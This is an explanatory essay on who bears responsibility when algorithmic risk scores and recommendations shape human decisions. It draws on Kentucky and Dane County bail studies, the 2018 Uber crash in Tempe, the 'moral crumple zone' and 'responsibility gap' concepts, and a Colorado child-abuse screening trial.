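# AI Recommendations in High-Stakes Human Decisions: Who Answers for the Outcome

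## How a recommendation enters a human decision, and what responsibility means

Judges, doctors, caseworkers and soldiers increasingly see a computer program's output when they make serious decisions about other people. The program may estimate how likely a defendant is to commit a crime, mark a suspicious area on a scan, or advise an insurer to stop paying for care. Formally, a person still makes the decision. Researchers disagree about how the program affects that person's share of the blame when the decision turns out badly. Some think that following the program protects its user from blame, while others think that the user ends up with blame that belongs to the people who built or deployed it.

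Bail decisions are quick and have a fairly clear purpose, which is to protect the community and bring defendants back to court. A judge who sets bail is therefore predicting how a stranger will behave. In August 2018, police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man named Keith White on drug, traffic and gun charges. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) recounts that Judge Megan Thornton set his bail at $7,500. White could not pay and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

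Kentucky's judges have software to help them forecast what a defendant will do. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how they used it by phone between 2011 and 2013. Within 24 hours of a booking, a court employee called a judge, described the defendant and the alleged offence, and could add a risk level of low, moderate or high. The judge decided in a few minutes. The software was a *decision-support tool*, which informs a decision that a person formally makes. The risk level was a *risk score*, a number or grade for how likely an outcome is, in this case rearrest or failure to appear in court. A *recommendation* goes further and states what to do, for instance to release the defendant without money bail. A judge who departs from the recommendation makes an *override*. In Kentucky, a judge could do this by saying a few words on the phone, such as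 "flight risk".

### Prediction and recommendation

Albright sorts judges' decisions into four settings by how heavily they rely on an algorithm. In the first three, the judge decides with no algorithmic information, with a prediction alone, or with a prediction and a recommendation. In the fourth, a rule based on the algorithm fixes the outcome. Much of the best-known research compares the two ends of this range. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg and colleagues that handing bail decisions to a predictive algorithm could cut jail populations by 42% with no change in crime. But courts, hospitals and lenders mostly work in the middle, where a person makes the final decision. An estimate of what the algorithm would achieve alone does not show how that person will use it.

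The step from a prediction to a recommendation looks small, and people often call both "the algorithm". It brings in a value judgement, which McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, make explicit. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant, if released, will offend or fail to appear. Let *c*₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, and *c*₂ the cost of releasing someone who does not. Release then has an expected cost of *p* × *c*₂, and jail an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*₁. The two are equal at

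*p*\* = *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂)

A judge who wants to minimize expected harm releases anyone whose risk is at or below *p*\* and jails anyone above it. If the judge thinks a bad release is three times as harmful as a needless jailing, the threshold is 25%, and the judge jails a defendant with a 30% risk. If the judge thinks the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%, and the judge releases the same defendant. The judge cannot learn from data about past defendants how harmful one error is compared with the other.

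Somebody has to choose a cut-off before a program can turn risk scores into recommendations. When Kentucky's legislature attached recommendations to the state's risk scores in 2011, it recommended release without money bail for every score below 14 on a scale that ran to 24. Albright points out that a cut-off of 2 would have fitted the same predictions, and would have pushed judges to be harsher than they already were. Whoever picks the cut-off therefore makes part of the decision in advance for thousands of people. Showing only the score does not entirely avoid this, because, as McLaughlin and Spiess note, a doctor may read a high score as advice to order a test even if the program gives none.

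### Following too much and following too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence should have led to a different decision. Drawing on earlier research, Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that decision support can produce this bias even when a person keeps formal authority. A high rate of agreement does not by itself establish automation bias. A radiologist who agrees with the software on 95 of 100 scans may simply be using good software, and ruling that out requires knowing what other evidence the radiologist had.

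People also err in the opposite direction. *Algorithm aversion* is reluctance to use algorithmic advice, even when it would improve the decision. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges' overrides were no better than random choices. So override rates alone don't show whether people are using good judgement or are biased towards following the algorithm.

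Both tendencies concern what the decision-maker believes. A person may also follow a recommendation without believing it, because following it is safer for their career. This incentive depends on which mistakes other people can see. If a released defendant commits a crime, the release looks like the judge's mistake, but nothing reveals the error when a judge jails someone who would have harmed nobody. This puts pressure on judges to be harsh, even if they don't want to be. McKay finds the same imbalance in lending, where a bank learns which loans fail but never which refused applicants would have repaid.

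A recommendation can shift this pressure. In Albright's model, judges care only about damage to their reputation, and advice to be lenient reduces the damage from a lenient mistake because the judge can point to the legislature that issued the advice. This protection from blame, gained by following a recommendation, is *cover*. McLaughlin and Spiess model the opposite case, in which a judge who releases someone against advice to jail and turns out to be wrong bears an extra personal penalty, *d*. The threshold drops to *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + *d*). With *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 3 as before, and *d* = 2, it falls from 25% to about 17%. A judge who puts the risk at 20% after hearing everything, including the recommendation, would then jail a defendant they would have released without the penalty, even though their opinion of the defendant is the same in both cases.

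Evidence from elections suggests that judges may follow recommendations out of prudence rather than trust. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. Rates of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. If the judges had come to trust the tool more, it is hard to see why that trust would lapse after the vote. The distinction matters in practice because training might help a judge who trusts the software too much, but it would do little for one who doubts the recommendation and follows it out of prudence.

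### Senses of responsibility

If a released defendant injures someone, the question of who was responsible has several answers, because "responsible" has several meanings. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) separate these meanings in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, drawing on a scheme by the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

*Causal responsibility* means only that someone or something was a cause of the event, not necessarily the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were sufficient for the result. The judge, the risk tool and the legislators who chose the cut-off may all meet that test. *Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties attached to a position, such as a judge's duty to weigh the case or an engineer's duty to test the product. *Liability* is the legal duty to compensate or be punished for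 harm. *Moral responsibility* means that the act is properly attributable to a person, whom others may then fairly blame. On this account, causation is necessary for both liability and blame but is not enough for either.

*Accountability* is the duty to explain a decision to someone who can impose consequences. Porter and colleagues use the word differently, for exposure to moral sanction. A judge can owe an appeal court an explanation without being blameworthy, and an official can be blameworthy even if nobody is entitled to demand an explanation.

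Porter and colleagues hold that software can be a cause and have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. They argue that it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act otherwise, and that it cannot be liable because no legal system treats it as a legal person. They also set conditions for assigning a role fairly. One is that the person must be able to carry out the role in practice. For example, they say the role of a driver who must take over instantly from an automated car fails this condition.

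### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that learning machines will unavoidably cause some harms for which no human meets the conditions for blame. A person is responsible for an action only if she knew the particular facts surrounding it and had control, meaning that she could freely choose among alternatives in light of those facts. With ordinary machines, someone meets these conditions. If the machine runs as the manual specifies, its operator can predict what it will do and is responsible for the results. If it departs from the manual, the manufacturer is responsible.

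A machine that keeps learning while in use does not fit this arrangement. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores images of the ground it has crossed, learns which ground is easy, and drives into a hole. The operator did not tell it to go there. The programmer can say the algorithm was sound and the error came from data the rover gathered on Mars. Neither could have predicted or prevented the move. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or accept a *responsibility gap*, in which nobody meets the usual conditions for being held responsible for a harm.

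*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes a debate that ranges from fatalists, who think the gap cannot be closed, to deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope with it. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage. It argues that software which merely optimises a quantity cannot bear responsibility, so all of it stays with people: designers answer for the architecture, deployers for the setting and the pressures they create in it, and operators for checking the output.

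The reply is strongest on designers and deployers. Even if nobody could foresee that the rover would drive into that particular hole, anyone could foresee that a learning rover would sometimes drive into holes, and someone decided to send it anyway. Matthias partly concedes this by allowing that a manufacturer might answer for selling a learning elevator without adequate warnings. The reply is weaker on operators, because a duty to check the output does not mean they are able to. For example, a judge who hears only the word "moderate" over the phone has little to check.

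Matthias's argument also fits decision support less well than its fame suggests. The Kentucky tool was a fixed checklist that did not learn from use. One of his own examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. He considers having a human expert verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but sets the idea aside because nobody would need the program if an expert were available. Hospitals and courts have since adopted this arrangement, called *human oversight*. It is a rule or practice that requires a person to review a system's output and be able to reject it, and some European legislation makes it a legal duty. Human oversight ensures that there is always someone to blame, but that person may not be the right one.

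### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this worry. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a *moral crumple zone* is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation. The term covers more than scapegoating, because the structure of the system can direct blame towards the operator without anyone intending it. Elish's example is an airliner's autopilot. Under the certification rules, the autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot can be counted as having failed.

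Elish does not claim that crumple zones always form. She expects them where an accident becomes news at once and an operator was visibly in a position to act. Neither was true of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents. The technicians could learn of the malfunction only from patients who felt pain, and by the time the public heard of it, investigators had already placed the fault with the manufacturer after months of inquiry.

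On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car running Uber's automated driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the NTSB, the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it registered that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could only make a crash less severe, and had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. That left hard braking to the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one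 second before it.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road, while distracted by her phone, as the probable cause. It found that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. But it also called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing causes. Uber had removed the second employee who used to ride in each car, and it rarely reviewed its recordings of drivers at work.

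The law treated the company and the driver differently. Uber settled with Herzberg's family (Meyer, 2019). In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor, Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, in a letter that gave no further reasons. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Arizona State Law Journal, *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. In court, her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame for putting her in the car alone, and the prosecutor answered that she "had one job and one job only" (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023).

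Vasquez is not quite a clean example of a moral crumple zone. She had a brake pedal and, by the NTSB's account, enough time to use it, so some of the blame was hers. The concept describes how blame was divided better than it describes the verdict on her, since investigators found failures by both the driver and the company, but only the driver was criminally convicted. Her job also differed from a judge's. She had to interrupt a machine that was already acting, whereas a bail recommendation has no effect until somebody adopts it. That might give the judge more real control than Vasquez had, but it might equally make the judge easier to blame.

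### Two predictions

If a recommendation protects the person who follows it, we would expect someone who follows it to a bad outcome to face less blame, or fewer lawsuits, than someone who reaches the same outcome against advice. We would also expect people who make these decisions to follow recommendations more over time, especially where their errors are public. If the person is instead a crumple zone, we would expect following the recommendation to offer little protection, and blame to fall on whoever was nearest the harm rather than on the vendor, the managers who bought the software or the officials who chose the cut-off.

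The two predictions can both be true. Cover is about whether a person is safer following the software or overriding it, while the crumple zone is about how much of the blame that person bears compared with everyone else involved. A doctor could be safer for having followed the software and still carry more of the blame than the firm that wrote it. Testing both claims requires asking what would have happened to the same doctor after an override and what happened to the firm.

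## Bail hearings in Kentucky and Wisconsin

Some of the best evidence on whether recommendations protect decision-makers from blame comes from bail hearings. In 2011, Kentucky began giving judges a recommendation for some defendants and not for others, when risk scores were already available for all of them. Nobody recorded who was blamed when a release went wrong, so researchers have looked at whether judges changed their decisions as they would if the recommendation made leniency safer for them.

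Money bail is a sum a court requires before it releases an arrested person to await trial. The judge can instead release the person without requiring payment. A defendant who cannot pay stays in jail without having been convicted. McKay notes that a few days in jail can make someone lose a job, and that people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. In most states, a defendant who cannot pay can hire a bail bond company to put up the money. Kentucky bans these companies. If nobody has paid within 24 hours, a court employee called a pretrial officer tells the court, and the judge can reconsider.

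### Thirteen points and fourteen

The pretrial officer also calculated the risk score by asking twelve yes-or-no questions and adding up the points. Kentucky's own staff had built the tool from the state's past cases. These are the points in force from March 2011 to June 2013, as Albright lists them, with an invented defendant as an example.

| Factor | Points | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No verified local address over the past year | 2 | 0 |
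| No verified means of support | 1 | 0 |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 | 0 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 | 7 |
| Missed court date, or active warrant for one (felony or misdemeanour) | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court date for a traffic offence | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for a violent crime | 1 | 0 |
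| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 | 2 |
| Earlier conviction for felony escape | 3 | 0 |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **24** | **13** |

Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. The judge heard only the risk level. The man in the example has a job and a settled address, and his 13 points make him a moderate risk. If he had lost the job a week earlier and had no other means of support, he would score 14, and the judge would hear that he was a high risk.

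Until June 2011, the extra point changed only the man's label. Then a new law, House Bill 463, recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants and made no recommendation about high-risk ones. After that, losing his job would also have meant losing the recommendation for release, and the judge would not have known that he missed it by one point.

The legislature wanted fewer people in jail and was asking judges for a large change. About 90% of cases scored below 14, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. A cut-off that matched judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4.

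### What a mistake costs the judge

Albright's model explains why a recommendation might change a decision even if it tells the judge nothing about the defendant. The judge compares two expected costs, both of them costs to the judge personally:

- **Money bail:** the chance that the defendant stays in jail, multiplied by the cost to the judge of a detention.
- **Release without money bail:** the chance of misconduct, multiplied by the cost to the judge when a released defendant offends or fails to appear.

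The judge chooses whichever is smaller. If a defendant pays the bail and then offends, the model sets the judge's cost at zero, because the judge appears to have been right to be strict.

Suppose half of the defendants given money bail stay in jail, and each detention is a loss of 10 units for the judge. Money bail then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Suppose one defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct, and the blame for it would be a loss of 40 units for the judge. Release has an expected loss of 0.2 × 40 = 8, so the judge sets money bail.

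Now the legislature recommends release. If the defendant offends, the judge can say that the release followed the state's own advice, and the blame falls from 40 to, say, 20. The expected blame from release is now 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the judge lets the same defendant go. The judge still thinks the risk is 20%, but the highest risk the judge will tolerate has doubled from 12.5% to 25%. A defendant with a 30% risk would still get money bail.

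The rival theory is that recommendations affect decisions only through the information they provide. In Kentucky they added none, because the recommendation followed automatically from a risk level that the officer could already report, so the new law should have changed nothing. If recommendations instead make mistakes less damaging for judges, the law should have made judges more lenient towards low- and moderate-risk defendants but not towards high-risk ones.

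The model includes a penalty to the judge for detaining a defendant, but it is unclear why this penalty would exist if judges care only about their reputations and nobody can see when a detention was needless. Without it, the judge in the model would set money bail for everyone. This doesn't undermine the prediction, which requires only that the judge's penalty for a defendant's misconduct fall.

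McLaughlin and Spiess reach a similar result by instead adding an extra penalty for mistakes made against advice. That penalty could come from an audit or public backlash, or it could be psychological. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, so if a judge measures losses relative to the recommendation, a mistake made against it will hurt more.

McLaughlin and Spiess treat judges' reluctance to depart from the advice mostly as a defect, because an anxious judge will ignore things the program could not know, such as how the defendant answered questions in court. They prove that in some settings giving any recommendation does more harm than giving none. They suggest that designers have the program issue the advice that judges follow too readily less often, or give no advice when its prediction is least certain.

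Those conclusions assume that the judge and the designer otherwise want the same thing, but Kentucky's legislature evidently thought its judges were too strict. Albright points out that when the two disagree, a recommendation can bring the judge's incentives closer to the designer's aims. That is an improvement only if the designer's aims are better than the judge's.

### Separating the recommendation from the score

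To test the theories, Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. The broadest comparison is a *difference-in-differences*. It takes the change in lenient decisions for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the law took effect, and subtracts the change for high-risk defendants, who never received a recommendation. If something else had made judges more lenient towards everybody that summer, it would affect both groups and cancel out.

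Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points for low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31%, a relative increase of about 50%. There was no similar rise for high-risk defendants. The rise was between 10 and 20 points at every score from 0 to 13.

This comparison assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the recommendation, and there is little earlier data to check that. Kentucky had changed the scoring on 18 March 2011, so Albright had less than three months of comparable cases from before the law. The law ran to about 150 pages and made other changes too. It required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which changed who came before a judge. Albright dropped those offences from the data.

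A narrower comparison uses only defendants who scored just below or just above the cut-off of 14, who should be much alike. After the law, judges granted release without money bail 12.7 percentage points more often just below the cut-off than just above it. The recommendation cannot explain all of that gap, because judges also heard "moderate" for defendants below the cut-off and "high" for those above it, and defendants just above it more often had a felony conviction. Both differences also existed before the law, when the gap was 6.5 points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves about 6.2 points for the recommendation. Albright calls this method *differences-in-discontinuities*. Judges were lenient in only 16% of cases with a score of 14, so 6.2 points is a relative increase of about 40%.

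The law also required the officer to state the risk level in the phone call, which had been optional before. Some judges may therefore have started hearing the level at the same time as the recommendation. To estimate how many, Albright compared leniency between scores of 5 and 6, where the label changes from low to moderate but the recommendation stays the same. The gap in leniency was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If judges react to the label in the same way whenever they hear it, they were already hearing it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

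The other 20% of cases could account for at most 1.6 of the 6.2 points. The recommendation alone therefore accounts for between 4.6 and 6.2 points, an increase of 30–40% for defendants near the cut-off. This range allows for doubt about who heard the label but not for ordinary sampling error, and the estimates from the few weeks before the law are noisy.

Albright's last test is simpler and at least as convincing. It covers people arrested for a misdemeanour who scored 0, about 7% of cases. Judges had been setting money bail for about a third of them, even though they had no criminal record. After the law took effect, the share of lenient decisions in this group rose by 14 to 15 percentage points from 66%, a relative increase of 22%. Better information can hardly explain the change, because judges learned almost nothing from the label "low" when a person had no record.

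### Blame, obedience and convenience

These results fit the idea of cover, but the study doesn't measure blame. The data don't include complaints, news stories or lost elections, and they don't show what judges were thinking. Albright's wording has also varied. In a March 2024 version, Albright wrote that recommendations made mistakes less damaging to judges by giving them "reputational cover". In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright wrote only that the results are consistent with recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions".

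The more cautious wording is easier to defend, because at least two other explanations would produce the same numbers. A judge might follow the recommendation because it came from elected lawmakers and the judge believes they are entitled to set bail policy. That judge's view of the right decision would have changed, even without any fear of blame. Judges may also have followed the recommendation because it was easier. Setting money bail against it meant giving a reason, if only a few words, and people often take the option that needs no explanation.

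Older research has the same ambiguity. Albright describes work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on sentencing guidelines, which used cases where someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. Judges' sentences moved towards the mistaken figure. The judges can't have learned anything true about the offender from a wrong number, but they may have trusted it.

Albright has only anecdotes about blame itself. A reporter in New York found judges routinely saying in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. This case suggests that departing from an assessment can make a bad outcome worse for the official, but it doesn't show that following one would have protected anybody.

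### How long the change lasted

Albright's data end in mid-2013. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) follows Kentucky for longer and covers more than a million criminal cases. It found that the 2011 law changed bail-setting considerably but raised the number of people released before trial only slightly. Both can be true because some defendants would have paid money bail and gone home anyway. The change also wore off as judges went back to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reported that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of that rise had gone by early 2016.

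The decline is a problem for the simplest version of the cover theory. If judges became lenient because they could point to the legislature, they could still have pointed to it in 2016. The officials promoting the reform may have mattered more than the wording of the law. Esthappan (2024) interprets Stevenson's results this way in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, linking the decline to fading bureaucratic support. Or judges may have learned from experience that the legislature's advice protected them less than they had hoped. Neither study can establish which explanation is correct.

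In a 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that the tools had little or no effect on incarceration in Kentucky or Virginia. They also found very large differences in how closely individual judges followed the tools. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* quotes a federal judge's finding that local judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

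Albright has reported that Kentucky judges overrode the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk. The judges never saw the defendants, but the forms they used in those years recorded race. The judges might have been biased, or they might have expected more blame if a Black defendant offended. Part of the gap might also come from which judges heard which cases, given how much judges differed.

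Kentucky has also tried automatically releasing some people arrested for low-level offences, which left judges with no decision to be blamed for. *No Money Bail, No Problems* (Albright, 2025) reports that the programme cut the hours these people spent in detention by 43%. Missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the rise in rearrests was small and not statistically significant. Because the programme covered only minor cases, these results are limited evidence of how automatic release would work for more serious ones.

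### When the public is watching

If blame drives these decisions, judges should behave differently when they have more to fear from it. The judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, who faced competitive partisan elections, were more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. McLaughlin and Spiess's model predicts this if an election raises the penalty for releasing someone against advice.

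The election study is weaker evidence for the kind of cover that Albright has in mind, because advice to detain pushes a nervous judge in the direction the judge was already leaning. Kentucky's advice pushed judges toward release. Angelova and colleagues found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime, even though nothing about the cases in front of them had changed. This suggests that advice to release may not protect a judge when voters are paying attention.

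Esthappan interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large city courts. They described using the scores selectively, citing one to justify a strict decision when they were short of time, torn between legal duties or under public scrutiny. This is the closest thing to direct evidence that judges use the scores as cover. It differs from Albright's picture because a judge who can choose when to mention a score doesn't have to follow it to benefit from it. Interviews can't show how many decisions would have come out differently without the scores.

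In a national survey that Esthappan cites, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with the risk scores, but 79% said they always or often made decisions consistent with the tools' recommendations. So at least 16% of the judges regularly acted in line with the tools without regularly agreeing with the scores. Some may have been following advice they doubted, and others may have reached the same decision for their own reasons.

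Albright describes David Hausman's study of a risk tool used by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains people it wants to deport. After ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, the release rate fell by 50%. The size of the drop fits the Kentucky results and suggests that such effects are not limited to elected judges. But ICE changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so Hausman could not tell how much of the drop came from removing the recommendations.

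### The Dane County trial

The evidence above concerns whether recommendations change decisions. Dane County, Wisconsin, set up a randomised trial to find out whether they make decisions better. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which Kentucky also adopted, in July 2013. The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history to produce separate scores for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation of either cash bail or a *signature bond*, which means release without depositing money.

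The trial began in 2017. According to the A2J Lab, the Harvard Law School research group that ran it with the county, something like a coin flip decided whether the judicial officer in each case received a paper printout of the PSA's results. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They treat the decisions as those of one judge, who had the printout in some cases and not in others.

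Bail decisions are hard to mark as right or wrong because, once a judge sets cash bail, nobody can observe what the person would have done on a signature bond. Randomly assigning which cases come with the printout solves part of this problem. Suppose each group has 100 people, 75 of whom would commit no new crime if released on a signature bond. Nobody can observe that number, but random assignment should make it about the same in both groups. If the judge gives signature bonds to 60 of the 75 with the printout and 58 without it, then 15 people in the first group and 17 in the second get needless cash bail. The difference is two, and it would still be two if the true number were 80. Researchers can therefore measure whether the printout reduced mistakes without knowing how many mistakes the judge made in either group.

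They compared three ways of deciding:

| Who decides | Result, judged by new crimes |
|---|---|
| Judge with the PSA, against judge alone | No significant change in overall errors, needless cash bail or releases followed by a new crime |
| PSA alone, against judge alone | More needless cash bail; no clear difference in releases followed by a new crime |

Showing the judge the PSA printout made the judge's decisions match its recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often. Across the whole trial, the judge's decision differed from the PSA's recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and the recommendation was usually harsher. Only some of those disagreements were overrides, because in the rest the judge had not seen the recommendation.

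The PSA did not decide alone in any group of cases, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for this comparison. They could work out what the PSA would have recommended for everyone, but not what would have happened if the judge had released everyone the PSA would have released. The range was still narrow enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed more needless cash bail. The differences were clearest for non-white and male defendants.

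How much that matters depends on how someone weighs the two kinds of error. If needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who commits a new crime, the data favour the judge over the PSA. Below that figure, they don't clearly favour either. The trial therefore can't settle the choice for someone who thinks a bad release is three times as harmful as a needless jailing, as in the earlier example. The data didn't favour the PSA alone at any weighting the researchers tried.

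The PSA's harshness may come from its cut-off more than from its predictions. A higher cut-off would have led to less needless cash bail but more releases followed by misconduct.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama3, an open language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It too was harsher than the judge. Llama3 is far behind current models and had none of the other information available to a judge, so the result is weak evidence of what a newer system could do with a full case file.

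### Two states, two questions

The Dane County results come from an interim dataset with about 40% of the trial's cases, and the researchers present them as an illustration of their method, not as final findings. A bigger limitation is that the results describe only one judge. Nearly two thousand cases can show a good deal about how that judge uses a printout, but not how judges differ, and evidence from Kentucky and Virginia indicates that they differ enormously. A judge who already sorts defendants well has little to gain from a score, and Dane County's judge may resemble the minority of judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues whose overrides did no worse than the algorithm. A trial with a weaker judge could have found that the printout helped, or that the judge would have done better to follow it every time.

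The Dane County trial was also poorly suited to testing whether recommendations protect judges from blame. Kentucky's recommendations came from the legislature, applied across the state and were much more lenient than the judges had been, so judges had a reason to change their decisions and could attribute them to the legislature. In Dane County, the judge received a printed recommendation in some cases, and when it differed from the judge's decision, it was usually stricter. A recommendation of cash bail gives no protection to a judge inclined to release someone. Dane County also introduced the scores and the recommendation together, so the trial can't separate their effects as Albright did.

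A judge who is better protected from blame can accept more risk and release more people without getting any better at predicting who will offend. Stevenson's results suggest that something like this happened in Kentucky, where missed court dates and pretrial crime both went up. If the tool had helped judges identify the safer defendants, they could have released a few more people without an increase in misconduct.

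## Screening reports of child abuse

Child-protection agencies provide better evidence than Kentucky's courts that a risk score can help people choose the right cases.

Child protection agencies in the United States receive about four million calls a year from people who suspect child abuse or neglect. Staff *screen in* a report when they send an investigator to the family, and *screen it out* otherwise. They investigate about half of all reports. When they screen out a report, the family often never learns that anybody called.

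As in bail, one kind of mistake attracts far more attention than the other. When staff screen out a report about a child who later dies, the agency can expect bad publicity and political pressure. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, suggest that this could lead agencies to investigate too much. A needless investigation can frighten and stigmatise a family, but it rarely becomes news. Agencies also have too few investigators to visit everyone, so a needless visit to one home can mean no visit to another.

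Pennsylvania law requires counties to investigate some types of report and gives staff discretion over others (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). Risk scores matter only where staff have that discretion.

### What the score predicts

In one large Colorado county, three or four teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to go through new reports. Someone reads out the call notes while others look up the family's history with the agency and any criminal records. The whole team must agree on what to do, and about three-quarters of discussions take less than 15 minutes.

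Before deciding, the team can look at each child's risk score, which ranks children from 1 to 20 by the estimated chance that the agency will remove them from home within two years. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, report that this chance is below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The chance therefore rises very unevenly with the score, but workers seem to have discussed only the score and not the percentage.

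The developers built the model from about 500,000 past records. Most of its predictive power comes from the household's earlier contact with child protection. If you picked one child whom the agency later removed and one whom it didn't, the model would give the first child the higher risk about 76% of the time.

The model doesn't use the new allegation, so a child with no history may get a low score even when the caller describes sexual abuse, which the law requires the agency to investigate. A child with a long history may get a high score even when the new complaint doesn't meet the legal definition of abuse or neglect. The score is therefore a prediction and not a recommendation, and the team has to combine it with what the caller said.

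A bigger problem is that removal is the agency's decision and doesn't directly measure what happened to the child. In *Racial Discrimination in Child Protection*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues studied more than 200,000 allegations and found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Suppose two groups of 1,000 children are in equal danger, and an agency removes 100 from one group and 155 from the other. A model that predicted removals perfectly would rate the second group as 55% riskier. Leaving race out of the model doesn't necessarily solve this, because a family's past contact with the agency can carry much of the same information.

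Developers chose to predict removal because it is one of the more reliable signs of serious concern in an agency's records. The alternatives have problems too. Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, at first also predicted whether someone would report the child again. The county's human services department explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) that later versions left out this prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

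Grimon and Mills checked the Colorado score against hospital records that its developers had not used. Across racial and income groups, children with higher scores later had more of the hospital visits that researchers associate with maltreatment. So the score contains information about danger, though it could still overstate the danger to one group compared with another.

### The Colorado trial

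Between November 2020 and March 2022, Grimon and Mills ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in the Colorado county. Teams could see the score for one group of households but not the other, and a household stayed in its group if somebody reported it again. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score, but nobody faced consequences for ignoring it. The teams' notes show that they consulted the score in at least 73% of the decisions where they could see it.

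Children whose teams had access to the score later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, or about 13 per 100 children instead of 17. An earlier version of the study, *Better Together?* (2025), put the reduction at 29%. If the score had made no difference, a gap as large as the newer 21% would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff for statistical significance.

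A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit meets that standard (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had registered the six measures in advance, but not this way of combining them. All six measures improved. In 11% of the cases assigned to have a score, a temporary fault stopped the team from seeing it, and those children fared about as well as children in the control group. These results are good evidence that the score helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

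The teams achieved this by choosing different children to investigate at a given level of risk. They screened in about 30% of reports with or without access to the score, and that share hardly rose with the score in either group. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when teams had access to the score, compared with 6% when teams did not. The children whom teams screened out with access to the score also went on to have fewer of the worrying hospital visits, which suggests that teams had become better at recognising who was safe.

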